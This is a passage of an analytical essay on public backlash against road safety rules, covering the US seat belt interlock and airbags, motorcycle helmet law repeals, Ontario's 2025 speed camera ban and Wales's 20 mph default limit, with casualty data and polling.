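Economic trouble added to the industry's resistance. The oil shortages of 1973 and 1979 hurt sales of large cars, in which airbags were easiest to install, and made politicians reluctant to impose costs on carmakers. These pressures would have existed without the interlock. The Reagan administration's deregulation went well beyond car safety, so memories of the 1974 interlock backlash can hardly have been its main cause.

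The evidence that the interlock's repeal influenced later airbag decisions comes mostly from Coleman. He accepted the technical and economic arguments for airbags but gave public opinion as his reason for refusing to require them. If he had adopted Gregory's timetable, passive protection for drivers would have become compulsory in September 1979, more than a year before Reagan's election. Adams's rule was not due to start until September 1981, so the new administration could cancel it before it affected any cars. The fear of another interlock may therefore have delayed passive protection by much more than the seven months between the two secretaries' decisions.

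That is far from certain. Congress might have rejected a rule issued in 1976, and manufacturers would certainly have pressed for more time. The longer schedule in the 1977 rule was partly a response to what the industry said it needed. Most plausibly, the manufacturers would have delayed airbags for years anyway, and the interlock helped them at two points, by frightening Coleman and by weakening automatic belts.

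The delay probably caused fewer deaths than people believed at the time. In 1984 NHTSA assumed that airbags alone would cut front-seat deaths by 20% to 40%. In 2001 it found that they had cut driver deaths by 14%. Early passenger airbags also inflated so forcefully that, until the late 1990s, they were killing more children than they saved. But NHTSA credited airbags with saving nearly 14,000 people by January 2004, and an earlier requirement would almost certainly have saved many others.

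### From new rules to recalls

A backlash can also change how an agency works. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that NHTSA retreated from its original task of making manufacturers build safer cars. It wrote fewer ambitious rules and put more effort into recalls. A recall makes a company fix defective cars, but it cannot add protection that the cars were never designed to have.

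Mashaw and Harfst blame the courts for much of NHTSA's shift from rulemaking to recalls. Judges demanded detailed evidence for new rules, which made rulemaking slow and risky, but they usually supported the agency when it ordered a recall. NHTSA also learned a political lesson from the interlock. But the same 1974 act made recalls more attractive by requiring free repairs, so the shift was partly a response to stronger powers and not only a retreat from public anger.

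The interlock also changed how officials thought about rules. The law that created federal car safety standards did not mention public acceptance, but after 1974, Albaum writes, regulators worried about it in nearly every decision on automatic protection, and federal courts came to treat it as implied by the law. This concern could be useful. When airbags began killing children in the 1990s, it helped persuade NHTSA to let manufacturers make them less powerful, and deaths from airbags fell sharply.

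### Belt laws and the recovery

Dole's escape clause gave manufacturers a strong reason to campaign for seat belt laws, because they might not have to install airbags if enough states passed them. The industry set up a lobbying group called Traffic Safety Now, and top executives appealed to state legislators in person. New York was the first state to pass a belt law.

Resistance to seat belt laws was fierce, and people objected more to compulsion than to discomfort. *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) describes a Michigan legislator who received hate mail comparing him to Hitler after he proposed a fine for not buckling up. At least eight states voted down belt laws. In November 1986, voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed laws that had been in force for little more than a year at most.

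The repeals did not last, and both states had new belt laws within a few years of each other, Nebraska by 1993 and Massachusetts by 1994. The repeals also did not start a national trend. According to the Transportation Research Board, belt laws covered 93% of Americans by the time Traffic Safety Now closed in 1992. Still, the two referendums show that a cheap, effective safeguard can lose a popular vote in its first years, before people have got used to it.

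Resistance to belt laws also helped to save the airbag rule. Many states passed laws with fines that were too low, or that let police ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. The share of the population under adequate laws therefore never reached the two-thirds needed to cancel the rule, and manufacturers had to provide automatic protection. They began with automatic belts but soon switched to airbags, which customers preferred. Congress had once made airbags harder to require, but in 1991 it ordered them for all new cars from the 1998 model year and all new light trucks from the 1999 model year.

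Belt use rose from about 14% in the early 1980s to 75% by the early 2000s and, as Roos reports, more than 90% by 2020. In New Hampshire, the only state without a belt law for adults, belt use was about 70%. The interlock had briefly doubled belt use in new cars, roughly. State laws produced a much larger, lasting increase, although they took decades and relied on the kind of compulsion that Americans had said they disliked in 1978.

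### The interlock ban today and the "kill switch"

Congress partly lifted the interlock ban in 2012, in a transportation law known as MAP-21. NHTSA may now accept an interlock as one way for a manufacturer to meet a safety standard, but it still may not require one. The law also removed the eight-second limit on buzzers. BMW soon asked NHTSA to let cars with belt interlocks skip the crash tests that use unbelted dummies. The ban on requiring interlocks, which was the part of the 1974 law that drivers cared about most, has lasted half a century and has long outlasted the restrictions on airbags and buzzers.

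In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress directed NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that detects a drunk or otherwise impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. This requirement resembles the interlock more closely than any other federal car safety rule does. The system has to work passively, so a sober driver should not have to blow into a tube or do anything else.

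The law requires the car's own system to detect impairment and does not provide for remote control by the police or anyone else. Opponents nevertheless call this a "kill switch" and warn that the government could use it to shut down people's cars. The system could also stop a sober driver by mistake, and even a very small error rate would be noticeable. If it made one mistake in every 1,000 starts, someone who starts a car 1,000 times a year would be wrongly stopped about once a year. Being stranded by a mistake was one of the complaints about the interlock that members of Congress repeated in 1974.

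Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky tried to cut off funding for the requirement in November 2023, but the House rejected his amendment 229 to 201. NHTSA asked for public comments on the technology a few weeks later. It then missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule, and by the end of 2025 it had not published a proposed one. Manufacturers will have at least two years to comply once NHTSA issues a final rule.

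This dispute differs from the one in 1974 because drivers have not yet used the system. Most of the anger at the interlock came from people who had to use it, whereas opponents of the "kill switch" object on principle and fear what the technology might do. Better engineering could reduce the number of sober drivers the system stops, but it would not satisfy people who object to any car that can override its driver.

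## Motorcycle helmet laws and their repeal

The repeal of American helmet laws in the 1970s shows that an objection on principle can help undo a safety measure even when the device works. In 1976, motorcyclists who opposed the laws helped persuade Congress to stop penalizing states without one, and by 1980 more than half of the states had repealed or weakened theirs. Helmets were also cheap, and most polls found majority support for the laws, even among motorcyclists.

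### The federal penalty

Before 1966, no state made motorcyclists wear helmets. The Highway Safety Act of that year let the federal government set standards for state safety programs. A state that ignored them risked losing 10% of its federal highway construction money and all of its highway safety money, as Livingston, who ran NHTSA's traffic safety programs, explains in *A Case for Helmet Use*. One of the 13 standards issued in 1967 called for universal helmet laws, which cover riders of every age.

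Most states complied quickly. Twenty-two had universal laws by the end of 1967 and 47 by 1975, according to *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000), a study for NHTSA. Some complied reluctantly. Michigan passed a law in 1967, repealed it in 1968 and passed it again in 1969. California never passed one, Utah's applied only above 35 mph, and the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the state's law in 1969.

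In July 1975 the Department of Transportation moved to penalize these three states. In Cycle News (1975), a riders' group praised California's government for accusing Washington of "blackmailing" a state that had already rejected such a law eight times. Encouraged by the American Motorcycle Association, riders wrote to their representatives, and Congress sided with the riders. Cycle World's *Up Front* (1976), an editor's column, celebrated the result as a defeat for "financial coercion" and a defense of individual rights, but did not mention heat, weight or any other discomfort of wearing a helmet.

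The amendment, which became law on May 5, 1976, barred the department from requiring states to mandate helmets for riders aged 18 or over. In *Repeal and Modification of Mandatory Motorcycle Helmet Legislation*, a review sponsored by Virginia's highway safety agency, Lynn (1978) writes that Congress apparently assumed the states would keep their laws anyway.

### Fifty years of reversals

Over the next few years 27 or 28 states, depending on the count, repealed their laws or limited them to young riders. Governors vetoed repeal bills in four states, but Maine's legislature overrode its governor. The trend partly reversed between 1982 and 1992, when seven states adopted or restored universal laws. The largest was California, where bikers had defeated one bill after another and the motorcycle club leader Sonny Barger had cornered legislators in hallways, according to the Los Angeles Times'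 *Bikers Push for Relaxed Helmet Law*.

Congress tried again in 1991 with a milder approach, offering grants to states that had both a universal helmet law and a seat belt law. States without both by October 1993 had to move part of their construction money into safety programs, but they did not lose it. *Motorcycle Safety*, a 2008 Congressional Research Service report, calls the federal incentives effective, which is true of the 1966 penalty but hardly of the 1991 program. Only Maryland passed a universal law after 1991, and 25 states without one let the federal government redirect their money.

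According to *Freedom Riders*, a 2005 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Congress dropped the transfer rule in 1995 largely because of lobbying by the Motorcycle Riders Foundation. Arkansas and Texas weakened their laws in 1997, and Kentucky, Louisiana and Florida followed by 2000. Louisiana restored its law for the second time in 2004.

| Year | States with a universal law | What had happened |
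|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 0 | No federal standard existed |
| 1975 | 47 | States had acted to avoid the penalty |
| 1980 | 19 | Congress had ended the penalty in 1976 |
| 1992 | 25 | Seven states had adopted or restored laws |
| 2001 | 20 | Congress had ended the second scheme in 1995 |
| Late 2026 | 17 | Michigan, Missouri and Nebraska had dropped out |

The last figure is the 20 states that the Congressional Research Service listed in 2008, minus the three that have since weakened their laws. The District of Columbia also requires helmets, but bills before Congress in 2026 would cancel its rule. One co-sponsor called this a first step toward rolling back helmet laws nationwide (Woodard, 2026, *Republican Plan To Ban DC Helmet Laws First Step Toward Rolling Back*). Safety groups publicly opposed the bills in November (Austin, 2026, *Congress Should Oppose Bills That Would Repeal Motorcycle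 Helmet Requirement in DC*). The complaint in 1976 was that the federal government was dictating local helmet laws. The new bills would have it do so again, this time to remove a helmet requirement, so the lasting objection is to helmet laws rather than to federal interference.

### An organized minority

Lynn asked highway safety officials in the states that had repealed their helmet laws what had led to the repeal. Officials in every one of those states pointed to the riders' lobby, and most often to ABATE, then short for American Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments. The staff of Easyriders, a motorcycle magazine, had founded it in 1971. Its members filled committee rooms, ran mail campaigns, visited legislators and held large demonstrations.

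These officials had some reason to blame pressure tactics for their defeat, but the riders describe the same tactics with pride. Reason reports that thousands of them at a time would ride to a state capital, and that they campaigned against politicians who supported helmet laws. In 1990 Minnesota riders got Arne Carlson to pledge to veto any helmet requirement for adults. Members of ABATE of Florida rode into Tallahassee without helmets, with a prearranged police escort, and put their helmets on to ride out. One former lobbyist thought many legislators had decided the issue "wasn't worth the trouble to them personally".

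Lynn's officials thought that legislators had mistaken the size of the demonstrations for the state of public opinion. The lobby also supplied its own research, including a claim that helmets cause ear calluses that could turn into cancer and an attempt to prove helmets useless with high school physics equations. The officials said that few legislators believed all this, but that legislators had no time to check it and it made them less sure of the real evidence.

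In Virginia, 81% of 205 motorcyclists and 92% of 1,519 other people favored the state's helmet law. Lynn also cites polls showing support from 55% of riders and 87% of the public in Pennsylvania, and from 62% of riders in Wisconsin. In Utah, only 29% of riders wanted a law that applied at every speed. The state polls may have overstated support for the laws, since a national Harris poll in 1978 found that 57% of Americans thought riders should be free to go without helmets. By 2001, Harris found that 81% favored requiring them. The riders' groups therefore won against majority opinion in some states in the 1970s, and against a large majority of the public in the late 1990s.

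Polls count supporters and opponents without measuring how much they care. A driver who supports a helmet law will not vote for a state senator because of it, but some riders will base their vote on the issue. Patashnik's account of backlash fits this case well, except that the riders who opposed the laws were also the people the laws protected.

### Liberty more than discomfort

Opponents of helmet laws seem to object more to compulsion than to discomfort. Helmets irritate riders because they are heavy and hot, and the president of ABATE of Florida told Reason that riders there had passed out at stoplights while wearing them. But if discomfort were the main grievance, a lighter and cooler helmet would have settled it. The American Motorcyclist Association encourages riders to wear helmets, requires them in the races it sanctions and does not oppose helmet laws for minors. It objects only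 to compelling adults. The Motorcycle Riders Foundation similarly says that it wants freedom of choice.

*Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law* lists another motive, the pleasure of riding without a helmet. This motive lies somewhere between irritation and principle. For many riders, the feeling of freedom is the reason to own a motorcycle, and even a perfectly comfortable helmet would spoil some of it.

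Riders who could not change the law found workarounds. In 1999 a Californian named Richard Quigley argued with two policemen for half an hour over whether a trucker's cap with a plastic disc inside was a safety helmet. Many others bought novelty helmets that give little protection. In a 2007 federal survey, 97% of riders in states with universal laws wore some kind of headgear, but only about 74% wore a helmet that appeared to meet the federal standard. In the other states, about 42% did.

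### How many deaths the repeals caused

NHTSA estimates that a helmet reduces a rider's chance of dying in a crash by about 37%. If a repeal cut helmet use from 100% to 50% and changed nothing else, deaths should rise by about 29%. Of every 100 riders whose crashes would kill them without a helmet, 63 would die if all of them wore one, and about 81.5 would die if half did. A rise much larger than 29% must have some other cause as well.

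Helmet use fell after repeal. Livingston reports that in Colorado it dropped from 99.7% of riders to about 60%, and that it was even lower among riders who crashed. Across the country, motorcyclist deaths rose 46%, from 3,312 in 1976 to 4,850 in 1979.

Most of that increase probably came from more riding. In the federal figures that Preusser and colleagues compiled, deaths of motorcycle operators and miles traveled both rose by 44% over those three years. The death rate per mile was the same in 1979 as in 1976, although it was higher in the two years between. Mileage estimates for motorcycles are unreliable, and NHTSA later stopped using them as its main measure. Deaths per registered motorcycle rose by 31%, but that figure is also misleading if owners were riding more.

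Between 1976 and 1979, the share of killed operators who had been wearing a helmet fell from 59.7% to 46.5%. If helmets cut deaths by 37%, and if helmet use in the worst crashes had stayed at its 1976 level, about 3,830 operators would have died in 1979 instead of 4,067. On this rough calculation, the decline in helmet use accounts for about 235 of the 1,242 additional operator deaths, or about one in five. It would have raised the death rate per mile by only about 6%, an increase that could easily be missed because the mileage data are poor.

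Studies of single states are more informative because the change applied to almost every rider in them. Preusser and colleagues examined the 1997 repeals in Arkansas and Texas, which exempted most riders aged 21 and over. Observed helmet use fell from 97% in both states to 52% in Arkansas and 66% in Texas by May 1998. Operator deaths were 21% higher in Arkansas and 31% higher in Texas in 1998 than in 1996, close to the increases expected from the helmet estimate.

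However, Arkansas deaths rose only from 19 to 23, which could easily be chance. Ulmer and Preusser (2003), in *Evaluation of the Repeal of Motorcycle Helmet Laws in Kentucky and Louisiana*, later found that the state's death rate per 10,000 registered motorcycles had hardly changed, from 11.3 before the repeal to 11.4 after. The Texas rate rose from 8.4 to 10.0. Injury records are better evidence of an effect in Arkansas. Among injured riders treated by ambulance crews there, the proportion with head injuries rose from 20% in 1996 to 28% in 1998. More riding would produce more injuries of every kind, but it would not obviously raise the proportion of injured riders with head injuries.

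Helmet use fell from 96% in 1997 to 56% in 2001 in Kentucky, and from 100% in 1998 to 52% in 2000 in Louisiana. Average annual deaths rose by 58% in Kentucky and 108% in Louisiana, far more than the drop in helmet use alone could explain. The number of registered motorcycles also grew by 20% in both states. Allowing for that growth, Ulmer and Preusser estimated that the death rate rose by 37.5% in Kentucky and 75% in Louisiana, while the national rate rose by 18% between 1997 and 2001.

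Louisiana's figure depends heavily on the starting point. Deaths there had already jumped from 19 in 1997 to 34 in 1998, when the law was still in force. From 1998 to 2000, the death rate rose by 34%, which is much closer to the prediction.

The strongest evidence comes from states that both adopted and repealed helmet laws. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 20 studies of death rates and found that most rates were 20% to 40% lower under universal laws. Where researchers had followed a state through both changes, the death rate fell when the state adopted the law and rose by a similar amount when the state repealed it. California's law took effect in January 1992, and motorcyclist deaths dropped from 523 to 327 within a year. Reason's *Motorcycle Helmet Laws Save Lives, but Not Very Many* reports a smaller effect from a later national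 study, which found death rates 11.1% lower under universal laws than with no law.

The same study found no measurable benefit from laws covering only young riders. Police cannot easily tell a rider's age, and in Texas, injured young riders whom the law still covered also wore helmets less often after the repeal. Most legislatures that gave in to the riders kept a law for minors, which looked like a compromise but preserved very little of the protection.

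The newest repeals have produced weaker evidence so far. Missouri exempted insured riders aged 26 and over in 2020. Deaths had risen by 47% by 2023, to a record 174, but the state's transportation department described this only as a correlation (KCUR, 2024). On January 1, 2024, Nebraska began exempting riders aged 21 and over who had taken a safety course. Deaths there rose from 22 in 2023 to 32 in 2024 while registrations stayed flat, according to NDOT's *Nebraska Motorcycle Fatalities vs. Registrations* (2025). However, 34 riders died in 2020 under the old law, and the average for the nine years before the repeal was 25. With numbers this small, a year with 32 deaths would not be surprising even if nothing had changed.

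KLKN's *Study*, a local television report, gave a more dramatic figure from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Trauma hospitals in Lincoln and Omaha treated 294 injured motorcyclists in 2024, up from 140 the year before. The repeal can hardly have caused the whole increase, because although helmets make injuries less severe, NHTSA estimates that they reduce the chance of being injured at all by only 9%. Most of the increase must be due to more riding, or to a change in which patients went to trauma hospitals or how the researchers counted them.

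The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that universal helmet laws in every state since the mid-1970s would have saved more than 20,000 lives over nearly half a century, or several hundred a year. NHTSA estimated that helmets would have saved 728 more lives in 2005 if every rider had worn one, but no law gets every rider to wear one.

### The loss of the wider penalty

The section of the 1976 act that dealt with helmets also took away the Transportation Secretary's power to withhold 10% of a state's construction money for failing to meet any of the federal highway safety standards. Riders had objected only to the helmet standard, but the change removed the strongest means of enforcing the others too.

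It is hard to say how much this reduced safety. Livingston, who was in a good position to know, gives no example of a state that abandoned another safety program as a result. But the penalty had worked mainly as a threat. Dozens of states had passed helmet laws because of it before the department tried to use it against the last three. Without that threat, states would have passed over measures they might otherwise have adopted, and nobody can count those.

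In 1976 an agency lost its standing authority to penalize states, but Congress could still write penalties itself. In 1984 it threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and every state complied. A drinking age is easier to defend politically, since the people it restricts outgrow it within three years. After 1976, each new penalty needed its own majority in Congress and lasted only as long as Congress supported it, which for helmets was four years.

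### Whose risk it is

The libertarian argument starts from the claim that a rider without a helmet endangers mainly himself. The Illinois court accepted this in 1969, but nearly every other court rejected it. A federal court in Massachusetts gave the usual answer in 1972: "From the moment of the injury, society picks the person up off the highways". Taxpayers may then pay for the rider's hospital care, his unemployment benefits and the support of his family. After losing in court, the riders turned to the legislatures.

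Reason objects that this argument has no natural limit, since public expense would justify banning motorcycles even more than requiring helmets, and could apply just as well to smoking or overeating. The magazine also argues that the sums are small. By its reading of NHTSA's figures, a universal law in Minnesota would prevent about a dozen deaths a year. Its point about extra riding also has some force, because if people ride more once they can leave the helmet at home, some of the additional deaths come from trips they wanted to make.

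Supporters of the laws reply that the costs are large and that other people pay many of them. One estimate in the Congressional Research Service report puts the average cost of a crash injury at $302,000 for a rider without a helmet and $71,000 for a rider with one. Only about half of crash victims have private health insurance. But most of the $302,000 is lost work and diminished quality of life, which fall largely on the injured rider and the family. The public expense is too small a part of the harm to justify the laws by itself.

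A better argument for helmet laws than the cost argument is that the deaths matter in themselves. *Paternalism and its discontents* (Jones and Bayer, 2007), a history of the laws, argues that worries about individual liberty have shaped public health policy despite overwhelming evidence that the laws save lives. It asks whether public health can develop an ethics that openly calls on government to protect people from their own choices. This defense would at least address the riders' objection. Its supporters would also have to say where such protection stops, which supporters of the cost argument have never managed to do either.

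### Why belt laws survived

While states repealed helmet laws, they passed more seat belt laws and made them stricter, although both kinds of law raise the same principle. Reason attributes much of the difference to motorcyclists being better organized. In 2003 Americans had 5.4 million registered motorcycles and about 136 million cars, yet drivers never formed a group like ABATE. Few people think of driving as part of who they are, and most found buckling up little trouble.

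Belt laws also benefited from industry support. Carmakers campaigned for them, hoping to avoid airbags, while motorcycle manufacturers recommended helmets but stayed out of the debate over requiring them, perhaps for fear of offending customers. Belts also save thousands of people a year, compared with hundreds for helmets, which made belts harder for legislators to dismiss. And police can see a bare head from three blocks away, so they stopped unhelmeted riders more often than unbelted drivers.

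Riders' organizations did not get used to helmet laws the way most drivers got used to seat belts. Florida's universal helmet law lasted more than 30 years, and ABATE was still fighting it when it ended. Most riders may have gotten used to helmets, since 51% of those in a NHTSA survey favored universal laws. But an organization needs only a committed minority, and each repeal in another state gave its members a reason to keep fighting. This fits the finding of Laurin and colleagues that people accept a restriction more readily when they believe it is permanent.

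Helmet laws do not meet more resistance than seat belt laws in every country. Weston (2023) writes in *Paternalism in Historical Context* that in 1970s Britain the charge of paternalism did more damage to the proposed seat belt law than to the helmet law. She thinks this was partly because the belt law would apply to drivers, a much larger part of the population than motorcyclists. Parliament debated compulsory belts regularly for ten years, and Weston thinks the repetition itself helped the proposal by making it seem inevitable.

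## Speed cameras in Ontario and the 20 mph limit in Wales

Ontario banned speed cameras in November 2025, about six years after the first ones went up. Wales cut the limit on most of its urban roads to 20 mph (about 32 km/h) in September 2023. Nearly half a million people signed a petition to reverse the change, but the limit still applies on almost all of those roads. Both safeguards slowed drivers down, but only one survived. Being effective did not save the helmet laws either. A better explanation than effectiveness is who had the power to end each safeguard and what they stood to lose by doing so.

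### How Ontario's cameras worked

From 2019, more than 40 Ontario municipalities installed over 700 speed cameras, according to the Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*. They put the cameras around schools and in other "community safety zones". When a camera caught a car speeding, the ticket went to the owner regardless of who was driving, a speaker told the provincial legislature (Hansard, 2025). The owner paid the fine to the municipality.

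Tickets often arrived weeks after the offence. Hardeep Grewal, a member of the governing party, complained in RED FM's *Ontario stops issuing speed camera tickets as of November 14, 2025* (2025) that a late ticket does nothing to stop someone who is speeding now. He had a point about individual trips, since a driver could speed past the same camera every morning for weeks before the first ticket came.

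The cameras still reduced speeding. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) and Toronto Metropolitan University compared speeds in 250 school zones before the city placed a camera there and while it was in place, between July 2020 and December 2022. The number of speeding vehicles fell by 45%, according to SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones*.

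The worst speeding fell the most. Linda Rothman, one of the researchers, said in Parachute's *Q&A with Dr. Linda Rothman on Automated Speed Enforcement (ASE) in Toronto* (2025) that the share of drivers going more than 15 or 20 km/h over the limit dropped by 83% to 87%. She also said that the 85th percentile speed, which 85% of drivers do not exceed, fell by just over 10 km/h.

An earlier release from the City of Toronto reported the raw shares for 204 camera locations, a slightly different set of sites and dates.

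| Speed limit | Drivers speeding before | Drivers speeding with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 60% | 43% |
| 40 km/h | 51% | 30% |
| 50 km/h | 58% | 36% |

These are relative falls of 28% to 41%, smaller than the 45% in the later study. The pandemic disrupted the data collection and changed traffic. But the cameras were mobile, and Toronto had only 150 of them even in 2025, so the 250 zones must have had them at different times. A citywide change in traffic is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. The figures measure speed, not injuries, although slower cars should injure fewer children.

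The raw shares also suggest why so many people opposed the cameras. More than half of drivers were speeding before the cameras were installed, and about a third still were with a camera in place. Nearly everyone who got a ticket had been speeding, apart from owners who had lent someone the car. A safeguard can evidently cause a backlash by correctly catching too many people.

### The "cash grab" and the ban

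Some opponents attacked the cameras with saws. Vandals cut down one on Toronto's Parkside Drive six times in nine months, according to CTV News' *More speed cameras cut down vandalized in Toronto*. Then they cut down 17 cameras across the city in two days. Premier Doug Ford began his public campaign against the cameras in earnest only after that, The Canadian Press (2025) reported.

His government's main argument was about money. On September 25, 2025, it promised a ban so that cameras would no longer be "a form of revenue" (Government of Ontario, *Ontario Protecting Taxpayers by Banning Municipal Speed Cameras*, 2025). Grewal called them "a cash grab" by municipalities.

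The charge was partly fair. A council that gets used to the income has a reason to put cameras where drivers speed most, which may not be where speeding is most dangerous. But a camera earns less as drivers slow down, and it can raise money and still improve safety. Barrie, a city north of Toronto, spent all its camera money on road safety and traffic calming, according to the City of Barrie's *Barrie's Automated Speed Enforcement program will end November 14* (2025).

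If revenue had been the only problem, the province could have fixed it without banning the cameras. It could have made every council spend the fines as Barrie did, or taken the money itself. It could also have required larger warning signs at every camera, and it now requires larger signs near schools that used to have cameras.

The province put the ban in a bill to cut red tape that amended 31 laws, then fast-tracked the bill with limited debate and no public hearings. John Fraser, the Liberal leader in the legislature, said Ford had ignored the SickKids study, evidence from municipalities and the advice of the Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police, and was "taking sides with the vandals". AMCTO, an association of municipal officials, noted in *The End of ASE* (2025) that it had also lobbied against the repeal. The cameras stopped issuing valid tickets on November 14, 2025, and Toronto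 took down all 150 of its own.

Some councils might have given up their cameras anyway. Barrie had decided to phase out its program, which was less than two years old, before the province announced the ban. Councils could already end their own programs, so the ban mattered most to those that wanted to keep their cameras.

The province replaced the cameras with a fund for speed bumps, roundabouts, raised crosswalks, curb extensions, public education and targeted policing. Speed bumps address both of the government's complaints about the cameras, because they slow cars immediately and raise no money. But they also inconvenience careful drivers, which the cameras did not, and workers have to build them street by street. How much protection Ontario lost depends largely on how many school zones got something that slows cars as much as a camera did.

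### The default limit in Wales

In Wales, a road with street lights no more than 200 yards apart is normally a "restricted road". On September 17, 2023, the Welsh Government, then run by Labour, lowered the speed limit on these roads from 30 mph to 20 mph. The length of road with a 20 mph limit rose from about 870 km to 13,000 km, or from 2% of the network to 37%. Councils could keep 30 mph on particular roads if they made a case for each one.

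The 20 mph limit had little opposition at first. In July 2020 members of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, voted 44 to 5 to consult on it, with support from all the major parties (Forster, 2020, *Wales votes to make 20mph the default urban limit*). By the time the limit became law, the Conservatives were voting against it.

Drivers mostly reacted after the 20 mph limit took effect. The petition to repeal it attracted 469,571 signatures, a record for the Senedd and equal to about 15% of the Welsh population. People defaced the new signs in many parts of Wales. Woods and Musselwhite (2026), in *Why has the 20mph limit become such a political issue*, report that opposition among Welsh voters rose from 54% in October 2023 to 72% in July 2024.

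The rise in opposition from 54% to 72% fits poorly with the finding by Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm that people resist a rule less once it is in force. The two polls may not be comparable, since Woods and Musselwhite warn that polling on the subject has been inconsistent. They also cite a study which found that posts on X were less hostile six months after the change and more often about safety near schools, though people who post on X are a poor sample of Welsh drivers. If opposition did grow, one reason may be that drivers had grounds to hope the limit would not last, since the government began reviewing it within months and the Conservatives promised to reverse it.

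The burden on each driver was small but constant. Transport for Wales' *20mph National Monitoring Report July 2025* (2025) found that journeys on main routes took longer on average, though journey times varied less. A Green member of the Senedd put the average delay at under a minute. Many drivers avoided the delay by ignoring the limit. Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data* shows that only 51.5% of vehicles on the monitored main roads were doing 24 mph or less in summer 2025. That was the lowest share since the limit changed, but it was up from 22.6% before the change, and the average speed had fallen from 28.5 mph to 25.2 mph.

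### Exceptions instead of repeal

Much of the anger was about particular roads. Bus operators, politicians and residents told a government review in early 2024 that some main roads clearly suited 30 mph and that neighboring councils were granting exceptions inconsistently. Ken Skates, the new transport secretary, agreed to "correct" the guidance (Ames, 2024, *Wales publishes 20mph guidance*). He heard complaints from April to August 2024, and in July he issued new rules with a £5 million fund to pay for changes.

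Under the Welsh Government's revised guidance, councils may restore 30 mph mainly on through roads away from town centers, or where there are few houses. The guidance advises against a 30 mph limit within 100 meters of a school, hospital or community facility, and where more than 20 homes or shops per kilometer face the road. Councils can depart from this advice if they explain why.

Councils varied widely in how much they used the new freedom to raise limits. Wrexham restored 30 mph on 52 sections of road, Anglesey on 22, Swansea on 17 and Carmarthenshire on 11. Denbighshire decided not to raise the limit on any of its 20 mph roads, as BBC News' *No 20mph roads to revert to 30mph, council says* reported. Cardiff received 933 requests, reassessed 192 roads and raised the limit on some of them. The government's own review of trunk roads, finished in February 2026, proposed raising the limit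 on stretches in seven places and lowering it to 20 mph in three others.

Drivers speed up when a 30 mph limit is restored. At five Wrexham sites, the average speed fell from 29.6 mph before the limit changed in 2023 to 25.5 mph in July 2025. By that September, just weeks after the council raised the limit again, it had risen to 27.9 mph, more than half of the way back. This is only two weeks of data from five sites, but it suggests that much of the benefit depended on the limit itself and not on a new habit of driving slowly.

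### Casualties

The best test of the 20 mph limit is to compare Wales with places that did not change their limits. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) compared the year to mid-2023 with the year to the end of 2024. It combined roads with 20 and 30 mph limits because most of those in Wales had changed from 30 to 20 mph.

| | Collisions, 20 and 30 mph roads | Collisions, other roads | Casualties, 20 and 30 mph roads | Casualties, other roads |
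|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | −22.5% | −0.2% | −23.8% | +4.4% |
| England | −4.7% | −1.3% | −5.2% | −3.1% |
| Scotland | +1.5% | −7.4% | +3.1% | −6.4% |

Collisions on these slower roads had been declining in Wales for a decade, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. But there was no similar fall in England or Scotland, or on faster Welsh roads. If the slower Welsh roads had matched England's, Wales would have had roughly 300 more injury collisions a year. Some drivers may have switched to faster roads, where casualties rose a little, and there are no official traffic counts by speed limit to check this. But the number of collisions on those roads barely changed, so diverted traffic cannot explain much of the fall.

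The trend in serious injuries is less clear because police forces changed how they record them. Dyfed-Powys Police began using a fixed list to classify injuries in 2023, and forces that do this report more injuries as serious. After adjusting for the change, Senedd Research found 17.4% fewer people killed or seriously injured on the slower roads. Deaths alone are too few to show much. On all Welsh roads, 96 people died in 2022, 84 in 2024 and 91 in 2025.

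The improvement paused in 2025, when the slower roads had 1,469 collisions, 2% more than in 2024 but still 22% fewer than in 2022. In April to June 2026 these roads had 378 casualties, 35% fewer than the 584 in the same months of 2023 (Browning, 2026, *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*).

Lee Waters, the former minister who introduced the limit, told Browning that casualties had not fallen on Welsh roads outside the policy. That was true up to the end of 2024 but is probably wrong for the latest quarter, when casualties on all Welsh roads were 25% lower than in the same quarter of 2023. If the 2023 total was close to the 2022 average of about 1,100 a quarter, the slower roads account for only about three-quarters of the drop, and something else was also reducing casualties or the number that police recorded. South Wales Police changed its recording system in November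 2025, and official statisticians have queried its injury records, as Peters (2026) noted in *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record*. The 35% figure is provisional and probably overstates the policy's effect, so the earlier estimate of about a fifth is safer to use. The final official evaluation is due in 2029.

### The 2026 election

Reform UK, a right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, made scrapping the default limit its first pledge for the Senedd election of May 2026. The Conservatives also promised to end it. In polling before the election, 55% of people said the limit reflected badly on Welsh Labour and 21% said it reflected well.

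Labour fell to nine of the 96 seats and lost control of the Welsh Government for the first time. Labour politicians believe the speed limit hurt them, according to Highways Magazine. It may have, but it can hardly have been the main reason, because the biggest winner, the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, took 43 seats after supporting the same policy in its 2021 manifesto. Many voters evidently wanted to remove Labour but did not care enough about the limit to choose a party that would abolish it.

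Plaid now leads the government and has defended the limit. In an autumn debate, the transport minister, Mark Hooper, called it "fundamentally the right policy", and the Senedd rejected a Reform motion to scrap it by 51 votes to 37 (Bro Radio, *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits*). But the limit was not safe, because Reform and the Conservatives had won 41 seats between them, eight short of a majority.

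### Why one survived

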